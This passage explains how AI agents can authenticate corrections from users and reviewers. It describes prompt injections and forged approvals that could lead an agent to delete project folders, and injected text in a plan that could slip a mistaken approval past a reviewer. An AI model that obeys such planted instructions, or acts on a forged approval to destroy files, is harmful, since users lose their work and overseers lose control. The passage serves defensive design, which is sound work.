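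The model still has to treat unmarked text as information rather than as a correction, and it may fail to. OpenAI reports that Astra is much more robust than Sol to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads. This robustness makes a forgery less likely to work but doesn't verify who sent a message. Where possible, the harness should enforce the correction itself. If a verified correction protects the project folders, the harness can withdraw the agent's permission to delete them. A forged approval then can't restore that permission, even if the agent believes it.

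Corrections that loosen a restriction need stronger proof of who sent them than those that tighten one. If an agent is deleting files to free up space, a forged order to stop leaves the user's disk full, while a forged approval could destroy a year of work. An agent can reasonably accept unverified stop orders if its work can wait, but not if it is halfway through moving files or defending a network against an attack.

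Authentication establishes who sent a correction but not whether it is right. Herd points out that injected text in a plan could get the plan past the reviewer. The reviewer could then send a mistaken approval through an authenticated channel. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer only the user's original instruction and the proposed command, without the material the agent has read. But the reviewer might then miss a genuine record that the folders have a backup, and refuse a safe deletion.
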